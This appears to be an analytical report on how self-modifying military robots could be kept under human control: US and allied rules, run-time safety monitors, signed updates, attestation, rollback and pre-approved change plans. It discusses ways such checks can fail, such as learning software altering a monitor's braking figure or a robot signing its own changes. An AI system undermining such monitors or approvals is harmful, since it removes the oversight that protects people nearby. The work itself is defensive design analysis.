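The White House announced a presidential memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons and called for a review every year. The deadline for the update fell in early September.

No updated directive appears to have become public by early December. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a Pentagon memo of 30 November that sets a timetable for a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems, due to begin operating by October 2027. Her article does not mention a new autonomy directive, but this is only weak evidence that none had been published, because the article is about a different subject.

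The 2023 directive is the latest public version, but there may also be an unpublished update. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The revised doctrine describes possible systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and it suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A new directive that took the same approach might relax the rules described here.

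### Human approval for code written by AI

The clearest rule on who may approve a change is in *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War instruction that took effect on 8 September. (Department of War is the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense.) The instruction encourages programmers to use AI but treats the resulting code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to security- or safety-critical functions, and all AI-generated code goes through the same or similar reviews and tests as code that people write.

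Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, points out that personnel could be held responsible under the instruction if things go wrong, because developers remain fully accountable for AI-generated code.

The evidence on automatic repair supports a rule of this kind, since patches that pass every automatic check can still be wrong. But the rule works only if the reviewer has time to read the code properly, and approval can easily become a formality if an AI system produces hundreds of changes a day.

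It is less clear whether the rule covers code that a robot writes on board, though the instruction's scope is wide enough to include it. The Department of War applies the instruction to all software throughout its life, including firmware and embedded systems, except software that it funds as research, technology development or prototypes. That software comes under the instruction once it moves into acquisition or operational use. Whether a change needs human approval depends on what the change affects, and there is no exception for changes that AI makes outside a software office.

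But the procedures refer to development teams, training for programmers, and reviewing code before anyone adds it to a "codebase". All the department's software is also meant to come from a secure and observable build process that records each component's origin. A robot operating alone in the field has no development team and is unlikely to qualify as an approved software factory.

The stronger reading is that the rule applies. Its purpose is to keep unreviewed AI code out of functions that could kill, and the danger is greater when the AI is on a robot that nobody can reach. On that reading, a robot may propose a new steering routine, but a person has to review it before the robot uses it. The instruction has a process for granting exceptions, so this is a strong default rather than an absolute ban. The instruction covers all software in operational use, so it also protects people around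 unarmed robots, whom Directive 3000.09 does not protect.

It is harder to tell whether the approval rule covers retraining. The instruction defines software mainly as programs made up of instructions, and weights are not instructions. But the rule refers to changes to "functionality", and a retrained recogniser functions differently. A separate paragraph requires officials to check the performance of every AI-enabled capability before deployment and to monitor it continuously in operation. These checks would catch a recogniser that had become much worse, but the paragraph doesn't plainly require a person to approve each new set of weights.

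### Testing software that keeps changing

The same instruction calls for testing throughout development instead of one large test at the end. Operational testers are to plan early, observe the developers, and accept automated test results and data from systems in use if these reflect real conditions closely enough. The instruction refers them to DoD Instruction 5000.98 and DoD Manual 5000.96, both from December 2024, for detailed methods. A companion manual from the same month, 5000.101, specifically covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

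The Department of War's software instruction does not list that manual, Directive 3000.09 or MIL-STD-882E among its references. All three remain binding where they apply, but a team that started from the instruction could easily overlook the rules on weapons.

Continuous testing suits a program that people update every week, because automated tests can run after each change and quickly show whether something has broken. It works less well for a model that retrains on board, because last week's field data describe last week's model and the testers may not have a copy of the current one. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) similarly ask whether the Pentagon's route for buying software can keep pace with AI systems whose data and models continue to change.

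### When officials must count delay as a risk

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo that limits repeat safety reviews of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a service may not repeat a review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials are to give interim or time-limited approval while others finish the paperwork.

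A corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance followed on 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new copy tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. The corrections mainly concern which lawyers handle the legal reviews.

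Much of this is sensible. Interim approval with an end date would have suited the Patriot correction well, and repeating a review of an unchanged system produces no new information.

It is hard to decide what counts as a material change. The incomplete improvement to the Patriot's clock conversion would have looked minor on a list of changes, although it may have contributed to the failure at Dhahran. With a self-modifying weapon, officials might not have a list. A counter-drone gun that had adjusted its own recogniser would still have the same name and use, and it would seem to be the system that had passed review unless it kept a record of the change and someone read it.

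The memo also makes rejecting a request more work than approving it. ExecutiveGov reports that an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and that the requester must alert the defense secretary's front office if no answer comes within 30 days. This gives someone who isn't sure whether a software change matters a reason to treat it as minor.

This matters more because many counter-drone weapons are exempt from Directive 3000.09's senior review, including guns that defend staffed bases against drones under an operator's supervision. If the services also skip a repeated safety review, the directive's requirement to test changes is the main check left. Nothing in the published accounts of the memo indicates that it suspends this requirement. A service can follow both by testing each change first and using the results to decide whether the change creates new risk.

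### Britain and France

Britain's main policy is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to AI across the ministry's work, from office software to weapons, so it also covers AI in unarmed supply robots. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and projects with greater ethical risk need approval from more senior people.

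The British approach is a better starting point than the American division between armed and unarmed systems, because a robot that carries casualties and one that carries a gun would both have someone answerable for the AI on board. But it relies on project teams and their risk assessments, so it properly covers a change a robot makes to itself overnight only if the team has foreseen such changes and decided who must review them.

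France comes closest to naming self-modification. In a 2021 opinion, the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, described a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one that can change its own operating rules beyond a set framework, particularly the rules for engaging targets, and can act without the military command assessing the situation. The committee advised against such weapons, and the French government has said it will not develop them. It accepts weapons with some autonomous functions under human command.

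The French wording puts the limit where the danger is greatest. Its weakness is that a weapon that picked its own targets might not count as fully autonomous if its software were frozen. The wording also leaves room for learning within a set framework, and whoever sets the framework decides how much.

### What the US rules settle

The American rules give fairly clear answers for most rungs of the ladder of changes, though the answers differ for armed and unarmed robots:

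| Change | Armed robot | Unarmed robot |
|---|---|---|
| Spare part | No new test if the original tests covered the switch | The same |
| Redistributed work | Tailored tests if the robot drives in a way that testers have not tried | General hazard analysis only |
| Settings within a range | No new test if the original tests covered the range | The same |
| Update written by people | Tests of the change | Ordinary software tests |
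| Retraining on board | Tests of the change, and a new senior review if the weapon is autonomous and now differs substantially | Performance checks, with human approval uncertain |
| New code written on board | Tests of the change, and human approval if it is safety-critical | Human approval if it is safety-critical |

For safety-critical functions, the rules come close to forbidding new code that no person has approved, and they require testing whenever an armed robot's target recogniser is retrained. Directive 3000.09 also requires that the military be able to disengage or deactivate AI that behaves in unintended ways, so a robot may not make a change that weakens its stop command, even if the change improves something else.

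The rules do not cover what should happen between a change and its approval. Directive 3000.09 requires changes to be tested but does not state that the testing must finish before anyone uses the changed weapon, though that is the natural reading. The software instruction requires a way to return to an earlier version but does not specify when a robot should use it. A robot that has lost contact could therefore have a forbidden change on board and a working older version in storage, but no instruction to switch back.

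A commander may not know that a weapon has changed. Under the directive, commanders must use a weapon in line with its design, testing and approval, and operators must get clear feedback on the system's status. The directive does not explicitly require this feedback to include whether the system has changed since its last test.

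## Safety limits enforced while the robot operates

US rules require tests of a changed weapon but do not specify what a robot should do between making a change and getting approval for it. Run-time assurance partly fills this gap without requiring the new software to be tested first. A separately verified monitor switches control from the untrusted controller to a backup before the robot crosses a safety limit. The controller can then change often, provided that the monitor, the limit and the backup stay the same.

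### How the parts fit together

Suppose the example robot has written itself a new steering routine. The routine's commands pass through a monitor before they reach the motors. The monitor measures the robot's position and speed, and predicts whether the robot could still stop inside its permitted area after carrying out the next command. If so, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, a switch gives control of the motors to a backup controller that does nothing except brake in a straight line.

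Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* why run time assurance suits software that changes. The monitor doesn't depend on how the untrusted main controller works inside, so engineers need not verify the monitor again each time that controller changes. The monitor and backup are also simpler to verify than the main controller, because they don't have to carry out the mission. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, and they advise against the method where a simple controller would be enough, since a monitor adds parts that can fail and gives attackers another way into the system.

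The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. In its usual form, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes, engineers certify the backup and the switching logic in advance, but not the main controller. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the same idea. The 777's main flight controller is complex, but a second one, based on the older and simpler 747, keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits.

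*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a later variant that checks the backup's plans while the robot operates, so the backup does not have to be verified in advance. If the latest plan fails the check, the robot can keep following the last plan that passed. Even a learned model could then serve as the backup, but the checker would have to predict the robot's movements accurately.

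The idea entered industry standards in 2017 with F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*, from ASTM, which publishes voluntary technical standards. The 2021 revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, is more useful for software that changes, because it lets developers upgrade the untrusted function after certification with minimal new approval work. Its worked examples include an autopilot that uses machine learning. The committee wrote it with drones in mind, so it can serve only as a model for ground robots.

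The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory, comes close to the top rung of the ladder, where a robot runs code that no person has reviewed. People anywhere can upload programs to drive its small wheeled robots. Hobbs and colleagues explain that checking every program beforehand would take the staff too long, so the laboratory treats each one as a black box and filters its commands to prevent collisions. A motion-capture system tracks the robots in a 12-by-14-foot arena, an advantage that robots would not have on a battlefield.

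### What the barrier condition guarantees

Obeying a limit now doesn't mean the robot can keep obeying it. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. A monitor therefore has to track the remaining margin, which engineers write as a number h(x). Here x stands for the robot's current state, such as its position and speed. The safe set contains every state in which h(x) ≥ 0. The monitor permits only actions that satisfy the barrier condition:

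dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. The designers choose the function α, which must be zero when h is zero and rise as h rises. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all at zero. A robot that starts inside the safe set will stay there, whatever the untrusted controller commands.

This guarantee assumes that the robot always has an action that satisfies the condition and that its motors and brakes can carry out. It also assumes that the equations describe the real robot. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds when the equations differ significantly from the robot.

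Suppose a robot drives at 5 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area. It takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is:

speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking) = 5 × 0.2 + 25 / 5 = 6 metres

The monitor must act at least 6 metres before the edge, because the robot needs that distance to stop. The margin h is the distance to the edge minus the stopping distance, so h is 10 metres when the robot is 16 metres from the edge.

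A simple switch would not intervene until the margin ran out, and would then brake hard. A filter that uses the barrier condition acts earlier and more gently. If the designers choose α(h) = h/2, with time in seconds, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by at most 5 metres per second, so the robot may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 10 metres from the edge, the margin is 4 metres and may shrink by only 2 metres per second, so the robot must brake at about 1.4 metres per second squared. Gradual braking is easier on a casualty on a stretcher, but the filter needs more computing power than the switch.

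### When damage makes the limit wrong

If damage halves the robot's braking to 1.25 metres per second squared, its braking distance doubles from 5 metres to 10, and it needs 11 metres in all to stop. A monitor that still uses the old figure intervenes 6 metres from the edge, so the robot crosses the edge at about 3.5 metres per second, 70% of its original speed, and overruns it by 5 metres. The monitor has worked as verified, but the braking rate its designers assumed is no longer correct.

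Self-repair can hide weak brakes, just as it can hide a failing motor. Snow can also halve the braking, without any damage.

The designers could set the monitor for the weakest braking they expect. For a range of 1.25 to 2.5 metres per second squared, it would always trigger the brakes 11 metres from a boundary. This is safe across the range, but a robot with full braking would have to start braking 5 metres earlier than necessary at every boundary. The robot could instead brake briefly after each repair, measure its deceleration and update the monitor with the new figure. It could also travel more slowly, since at 3.6 metres per second a robot with half its braking can still stop within 6 metres.

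A test stop seems the best of these because it measures the robot's braking instead of assuming it. But it creates a new risk if the robot's learning software can write to the braking figure, because a mistaken update could raise the figure and make the monitor useless. A sensible precaution is to let software lower the figure automatically but let only a person raise it. The monitor and its switch also need memory that the learning software can't alter.

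### Ground collision avoidance on fighters

The best evidence that run-time assurance works in military service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American fighters. Here the untrusted controller is the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor told him three times to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

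On the F-16, the system uses that one manoeuvre in every emergency. Its computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. The system starts the manoeuvre when the path, with a safety buffer, would touch the ground. This is the same as the 6-metre calculation, except that the aircraft pulls up instead of braking.

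The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with Lockheed Martin and NASA. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to pilots flying working aircraft into the ground. AFRL's undated summary, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. It also claims that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from these crashes, but this is the developer's estimate and deserves less weight than the count of rescues.

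The U.S. Air Force reports that testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure before the system entered service. Under the formula for failure-free trials, that record supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 560 recoveries, if the trials were independent and the system did not change between them. A monitor can build up such a record because, unlike a recogniser that retrains every night, it stays the same while the controller it guards changes.

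The designers required the system first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. They had good reason for this order, since one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out when pilots would welcome help, a 1995 study had them dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers then aimed for recoveries that start with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. A robot's commander may be just as impatient with needless stops, which is a drawback of always braking at 11 metres.

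Two features of Auto GCAS would transfer badly to a ground robot. First, it does not start a recovery if a supporting system has failed, which is reasonable with a pilot aboard. On a robot out of contact, the same rule would let untested software drive without a safety limit, so the robot should stop if its monitor fails. Second, AFRL notes that Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a terrain map. Hills change little over the years, but a ground robot may have to avoid a trench that soldiers dug the night before, which a stored map would not show.

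### Changing the software of the X-62A

The X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified for testing, has flown under the control of learned software. Developers first loaded that software in early December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In 12 flights that month, engineers sometimes replaced one AI pilot with another in minutes. An official told AFRL that his team could update the software from flight data and fly it again within hours without safety problems. He gave much of the credit to the aircraft's safety trip system, which disconnects the software when the aircraft exceeds preset limits.

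The X-62A faced a harder test in 2023, when it flew dogfights against F-16s with pilots aboard. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots in the X-62A could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) quotes a statement that student test pilots have since flown missile-evasion software through more than 100 test points.

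The X-62A is good evidence that engineers can change learned flight software quickly if fixed limits contain its mistakes, but weaker evidence for letting a robot change itself. People prepared and installed these updates on the ground, and FlightGlobal notes that a safety pilot is always aboard. The software was therefore backed up by both the automatic limits and a trained human who could notice problems the limits did not cover. Neither AFRL nor Kohler reports how often the limits disconnected the AI, which would show how much they contributed.

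The flights also can't establish that the learned software was safe. Even if all 21 had gone perfectly with identical software, they would support only the claim that no more than about 13% of flights go wrong. The team did not need a better figure, because it relied on the limits and the safety pilots to keep the aircraft safe.

### Recalculating limits in unfamiliar conditions

Auto GCAS and the X-62A work within limits that people set beforehand. A robot in conditions outside its design range may need new limits during the mission. Vázquez and colleagues tried to provide such limits with mathematical guarantees in the ship simulation they presented in April 2026, in which software added crash stops during the voyage. The software divides a voyage into situations, such as several fast vessels close by, and estimates how likely each is to lead to another or to a failure.

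The safety requirements were very loose, which makes the 14 successes in 20 cases less impressive. One requirement allowed up to a 99% chance that, at least once in the next 50 situations, the ship would have too little time to avoid a collision. The other allowed up to a 95% chance of at least one near collision over the same period. If every situation were equally risky, a ship could have a near collision in about one situation in 17 and still meet this second requirement. All six unsuccessful cases violated the near-collision requirement.

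The guarantee also applies only to the model. It assumes that designers listed the possible failures in advance, that the ship can recognise which situation it is in, and that its estimates of risk are accurate. Vázquez and colleagues represented unfamiliar conditions by randomly altering those estimates. They did not test a situation missing from the list. For a robot trained in summer, the first snow might be such a situation. The recalculation is promising, but the guarantee is too loose to rely on for a robot that works near people.

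Simple fixed limits remain the more dependable choice for now. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, still bases its run-time protection on Simplex, because testing before deployment cannot guarantee that a learning system will behave only as its designers expected.

### What a monitor can and cannot check

A limit suits a monitor if engineers can state it exactly and the robot can measure it with sensors they trust. One workshop case in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, for example, used a monitor to check the distance between a simulated warehouse robot and a human worker. Several limits on an armed robot are of this kind:

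| Limit | What the monitor compares | Backup action | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Wheel speed with a maximum | Brake | Wheels that slip on snow |
| Area | Position and stopping distance with a boundary | Stop | Jammed GPS, or weaker brakes than it assumes |
| Time | Clock with the end of the mission | Stop and lock the gun | A clock error, as in the Patriot |
| Weapon inhibit | Direction of the gun with a permitted arc | Lock the gun | A bent mount or faulty angle sensor |

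Safety limits can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that has to cross a forbidden boundary to avoid hitting the ground. A ground robot might have to leave its permitted area to escape a fire, so designers have to decide beforehand which limit takes priority. Stopping may also be a poor fallback in war, since a stationary robot carrying a casualty is an easy target.

Whether an object is a lawful target does not belong in the table, because a monitor would need a margin it could calculate from trusted measurements, and no sensor measures whether a truck is military. The monitor would need its own recogniser, which would be as hard to verify as the one it was checking. Even correct recognition would not be enough, because lawfulness also depends on circumstances, such as whether a soldier is surrendering or how many civilians are nearby.

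A second recogniser could still catch some mistakes. If each of two recognisers wrongly accepts one farm trailer in 100, and their errors are independent, both will accept the same trailer only once in 10,000. But two models trained on similar pictures will tend to make the same mistakes in snow. If their errors coincide completely, the rate stays at one in 100.

A monitor that enforces the other limits reduces the harm a bad target recogniser can do, but it does not make a self-modified one safe. A gun that can't fire outside a narrow arc, or after a certain hour, will hit fewer wrong targets. If the farm trailer stands inside the arc during the permitted hours, though, the robot can fire at it without breaking any limit in the table.

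The monitor can, however, detect a change to the recogniser by comparing a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with that of the approved version, and it can lock the gun if the two differ. After retraining on snow, the example robot could still drive within its speed and area limits, but it could not fire until someone approved the new model or the robot went back to the old one.

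## How changes could be approved, certified or restricted

If a monitor locks the gun whenever the recogniser changes, the robot stays disarmed until a person approves the new version. This is a minor drawback if approval takes an afternoon, but a serious one if it takes six months. The case for letting robots change themselves therefore depends partly on how quickly people can approve the changes.

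### From the programmer to the robot

Suppose programmers retrain the example robot's camera software on pictures of snow. They build the update by turning the code and weights into the single file that the robot will run. A careful team builds it twice, on separate computers, because a difference between the two files could mean that someone has tampered with one of the machines. Testers then try that exact file. If anyone changes it afterwards, even to correct a spelling mistake in a menu, the changed file has not been tested.

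The approving officials sign the file, and the unit sends it by radio or carries it to the robot. The robot checks the signature, the version number, and whether the file suits its hardware. It writes the update to a second storage area, keeps the old version, and reads the new copy back to make sure nothing is missing. The A400M's engine computers needed this last check.

The robot restarts on the new version while parked, with its gun locked, then tests itself and reports to its unit. If the self-test fails, or the unit doesn't confirm the update within ten minutes, a timer restarts the robot on the old version, which is called a rollback. The timer must be independent of the new software because frozen software can't start a rollback.

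*Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) proposes much the same order for AI systems in general: propose, validate, simulate, approve, apply, anchor and monitor. Anchoring a version makes it a fixed reference point for later audits.

Rollback creates a security problem because an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature. An enemy who can send files to the robot could reinstall that version and exploit the flaw. Designers can prevent this by having the robot keep a counter that only goes up and refuse any version numbered below it. The counter should rise only after the unit has confirmed that the new version works, because raising it at installation would also block a legitimate return to the old version.

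### What signatures and attestation prove

A digital signature uses two linked numbers, called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret, and every robot stores the public key. The signer's computer reduces the file to a short fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. The computer then combines the fingerprint with the private key to make the signature.

In a toy version of RSA, a widely used method, the public key is 3, the private key is 7, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33. If the fingerprint is 5, the signature is the remainder of 5⁷, which is 14. The robot calculates 14³, gets a remainder of 5, and accepts the file because the two fingerprints match. If an enemy has altered the file so that its fingerprint is 6, the signature still gives 5, and the robot rejects the file. A forger would need to work out the private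 key, which is easy here but impractical with real keys hundreds of digits long.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved this exact file, but not whether the file is any good or who is answerable for it. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that existing protocols can establish that an AI agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose registering each system and tying it cryptographically to an identified legal person.

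Robots can also require several signatures before accepting a change, such as those of any three of five officials. If an enemy has a 1% chance of stealing each key in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing at least three is about one in 100,000. If all five keys are on the same network, one break-in may be enough to steal three. Three signatures also add little protection if each official assumes the other two have read the test report, so it would help to make each one responsible for a different part of the review.

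Attestation lets a unit check what software a distant robot is running. As the robot starts, a security chip takes a fingerprint of each program and combines the fingerprints into one number. The unit sends the robot a random number, and the chip signs both numbers with a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents an enemy from replaying an old answer. The unit then compares the combined fingerprint with the one that the approved configuration should produce.

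The answer covers only what the chip measured. If the chip measures programs but not weights, a robot with a retrained recogniser looks unchanged. If a robot also learns by adding to a separate memory, as Singh and colleagues' robot does, the chip would have to measure that memory too. The fingerprint would then change after almost every new experience.

### When a robot changes its own software

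All these checks depend on the robot running the file that people signed. If the robot retrains its recogniser overnight, the fingerprint of the new weights will match no signature, and the robot should refuse to load them at the next restart. The unit could use attestation to detect that something had changed, but not to determine whether the change was an improvement.

Designers could give the robot a private key and let it sign the new version. The signature check would then pass, but it would no longer be independent, because the software that made the change would also have approved it. A recogniser from a faulty training run would get the same valid signature as a good one, and so would one planted by an enemy who had taken over the robot. The signature would still record which robot made the change. Removing the check would be worse, since anyone who got into the robot could then replace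 its weights unnoticed.

A better approach is for people to approve something that stays the same while the software changes, such as a list of permitted changes, a program that checks proofs, or a rule that the robot may only become more restrained. The robot could also run new software without letting it control anything.

### How fast people can update a mine-hunting drone

The best public evidence on speed comes from underwater drones that search for mines. They scan the seabed with sonar, and a learned model on board picks out objects that may be mines. The model needs frequent retraining because, as an official told Bloomberg in 2024, the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii.

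To update the Lionfish, an underwater drone, operators used to remove its software and mail it to engineers, who sent it back six months later. Taylor (2024) attributes this account to Doug Beck, then director of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and the US Navy started Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) in 2022 to speed this up. Five companies supplied software. The DIU's *Arize Ai — AMMO* lists the steps the Pentagon wanted: monitoring models in use, getting data off the drones, retraining, and preparing the new model for the drone's hardware, so that people could validate and redeploy it quickly.

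Major Nick Ksiazek, who led the project at the DIU, told Bloomberg that the time to deploy a model had fallen from six months to less than a week. The Navy now sends models remotely to drones that have surfaced, instead of taking the drones out of the water. Verdict, citing a DIU blog post, reports a similar fall, from six months to a few days. *Mean time to effect* (2026), published by Domino, one of the contractors, reports that retraining time fell from 12 months to 6 days and deployment time from 6 months to 6 days.

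These figures come from the office that ran the project and a company that profits from it, and there appears to be no independent measurement. Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026) reports that the company won a follow-on contract worth up to $99.7 million, and that a Navy spokesman could not immediately comment. A large improvement is still easy to believe because, according to Domino, software updates used to wait for hardware maintenance, and ending that wait could save months without anyone working faster.

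The scope of the new figures is less clear. If Domino's two stages happen one after the other, an update takes 12 days. None of these accounts gives the number of test cases a new model must pass. Mine hunting is also a favourable case, because sailors review the images and testers can replay recorded sonar. A targeting model for a gun would need more testing.

If people can update a robot in 6 to 12 days, self-modification is justified only for problems that can't wait that long. A jammer that changes its signal every few minutes might justify it, but an enemy who takes six weeks to find a countermeasure does not. A seabed that turns rocky in the middle of a two-week mission might also justify it, although the drone could instead carry a second model that people had already trained and tested on rock.

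### A change plan approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a detailed process for approving changes to medical devices before anyone makes them. Retraining can improve a device that reads medical scans, but a significant change normally needs a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a manufacturer with an approved change plan can make the changes in the plan without a new application for each.

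The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The first describes each planned change. The second explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks fixed in advance, and deliver the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, all of which must keep the medical device within its intended use. Test data should be independent of training data and generally come from different sites.

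The FDA will consider plans in which software installs changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on these changes. It also accepts that devices in different hospitals may change differently. If a manufacturer doesn't follow its plan, or a new version falls below the pass mark, the FDA counts this as a deviation. Selling a device that deviates from its plan is generally illegal, although the guidance is not binding.

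An approved plan guarantees that someone independent has examined each kind of change, and the test for it, before the first change happens. The safety of each new version still depends on how good the test is. A medical manufacturer also has staff who must review and document design changes, but a robot out of contact has only its checking program.

Changes that nobody can describe beforehand are harder to fit into a plan. The EU's AI Act raises a similar difficulty, although it exempts purely military systems. It requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes special treatment for learning systems whose provider defines the permitted updates and their expected effects in advance. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the European Commission has not settled whether a change counts as "foreseen" if it stays within known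 bounds but follows an unpredictable path. Learning in the field usually produces changes like this. A plan can limit how far each weight moves, but nobody can tell from that limit which objects the robot will then mistake for mines.

### A plan for a mine-hunting drone

Imagine a drone that searches a coast for ten days and rarely surfaces. Its recogniser gives each object a score between 0 and 1, and the drone reports every object that scores at least 0.50. Sailors later check the reports and treat the rest of the seabed as clear, so a missed mine could sink a ship, while a false alarm only wastes time. A change plan might look like this:

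| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted settings | Reporting score between 0.30 and 0.50; weights in the model's final layer within 10% of their approved values |
| Forbidden changes | The rest of the model, the test set, the checking program, the plan and the stored approved version |
| Training examples | Only objects that the drone has also photographed at close range |
| Fixed test set | 1,000 sonar images of mines and 5,000 of harmless objects, from several seabeds, which the training software can't read |
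| Acceptance threshold | At most 20 missed mines and 750 false alarms |
| Attempts | Three per mission |
| Expiry | 72 hours after installation, or when the drone next surfaces |
| Automatic return | Back to the approved version at expiry, after a failed self-test, or if the drone reports more than 200 objects an hour |
| Record | Every version, its test results and the area that the drone searched with it |

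On this test set, the approved version misses 20 mines and raises 500 false alarms. On the third day, the drone enters a rocky bay, repeatedly mistakes rocks for mines, and retrains on photographs of 60 of them. The new version raises only 300 false alarms but misses 26 mines, perhaps because the new photographs included no mines. It makes fewer mistakes overall, 326 compared with 520, but the drone rejects it because it misses too many mines. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns against deploying updates merely because they raise average scores.

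For its second attempt, the drone mixes in stored pictures of mines. This version misses 18 mines and raises 420 false alarms, so the drone installs it. After 72 hours, the drone returns to the approved version. When it surfaces, people decide whether to test the new version for permanent use.

An acceptance limit of 20 missed mines out of 1,000 gives weaker assurance when several versions are tested. A result of exactly 20 misses supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that the recogniser misses no more than about 2.9% of similar mines. A version that really misses 3% has about a 3% chance of passing. If the attempts are independent and all the versions are that bad, the chance that at least one passes is about 10% with three attempts and 29% with ten. Lowering the limit to 16 would cut the chance for ten attempts to about 3%, but a version as good as the approved one would then pass only about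 one time in five.

The risk also builds up over several missions. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes a method that limits the chance of approving any invalid version during a system's lifetime. Developers freeze each version before they simulate its test data, so the version can't have adapted to the test. The paper applies this to statistical software, for which a computer can simulate new data. Since a drone can't produce new mines to test itself on, its owners could give it a new set of test images whenever it surfaced. They could also count attempts across all missions instead of restarting the count each time.

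The plan fails if the enemy lays a type of mine that the test set doesn't include, because a new version could pass the tests and still miss every mine of that type. Returning to the approved version might not help, since it may never have been trained on that type either.

Mistakes in mine hunting can often be corrected if they are found before a ship enters the area. If a temporary version turns out to be bad, the record shows which area the drone has to search again. A similar plan for a gun would be much riskier because a shot can't be undone.

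### A proof attached to the change

In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, described proof-carrying code, a way for a computer to check that a program from an untrusted source obeys a safety policy. The computer's owner publishes the policy, such as "the program never writes outside its own memory", and whoever writes the program attaches a mathematical proof that it complies. The computer works out from the code what must be proved, then checks each step of the proof. If anyone alters the code or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

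Proof-carrying code would suit a robot that writes its own steering routine, because the check doesn't depend on who wrote the routine or how. The safety policy might require that the routine never command more than 100 newtons from a motor, always finish within 10 milliseconds, and never touch the emergency stop's memory. People would sign the policy and the checker, and neither would have to change when the routine did. Checking can also be fast. It took 1 to 3 milliseconds in Necula and Lee's tests on short programs that filter network traffic.

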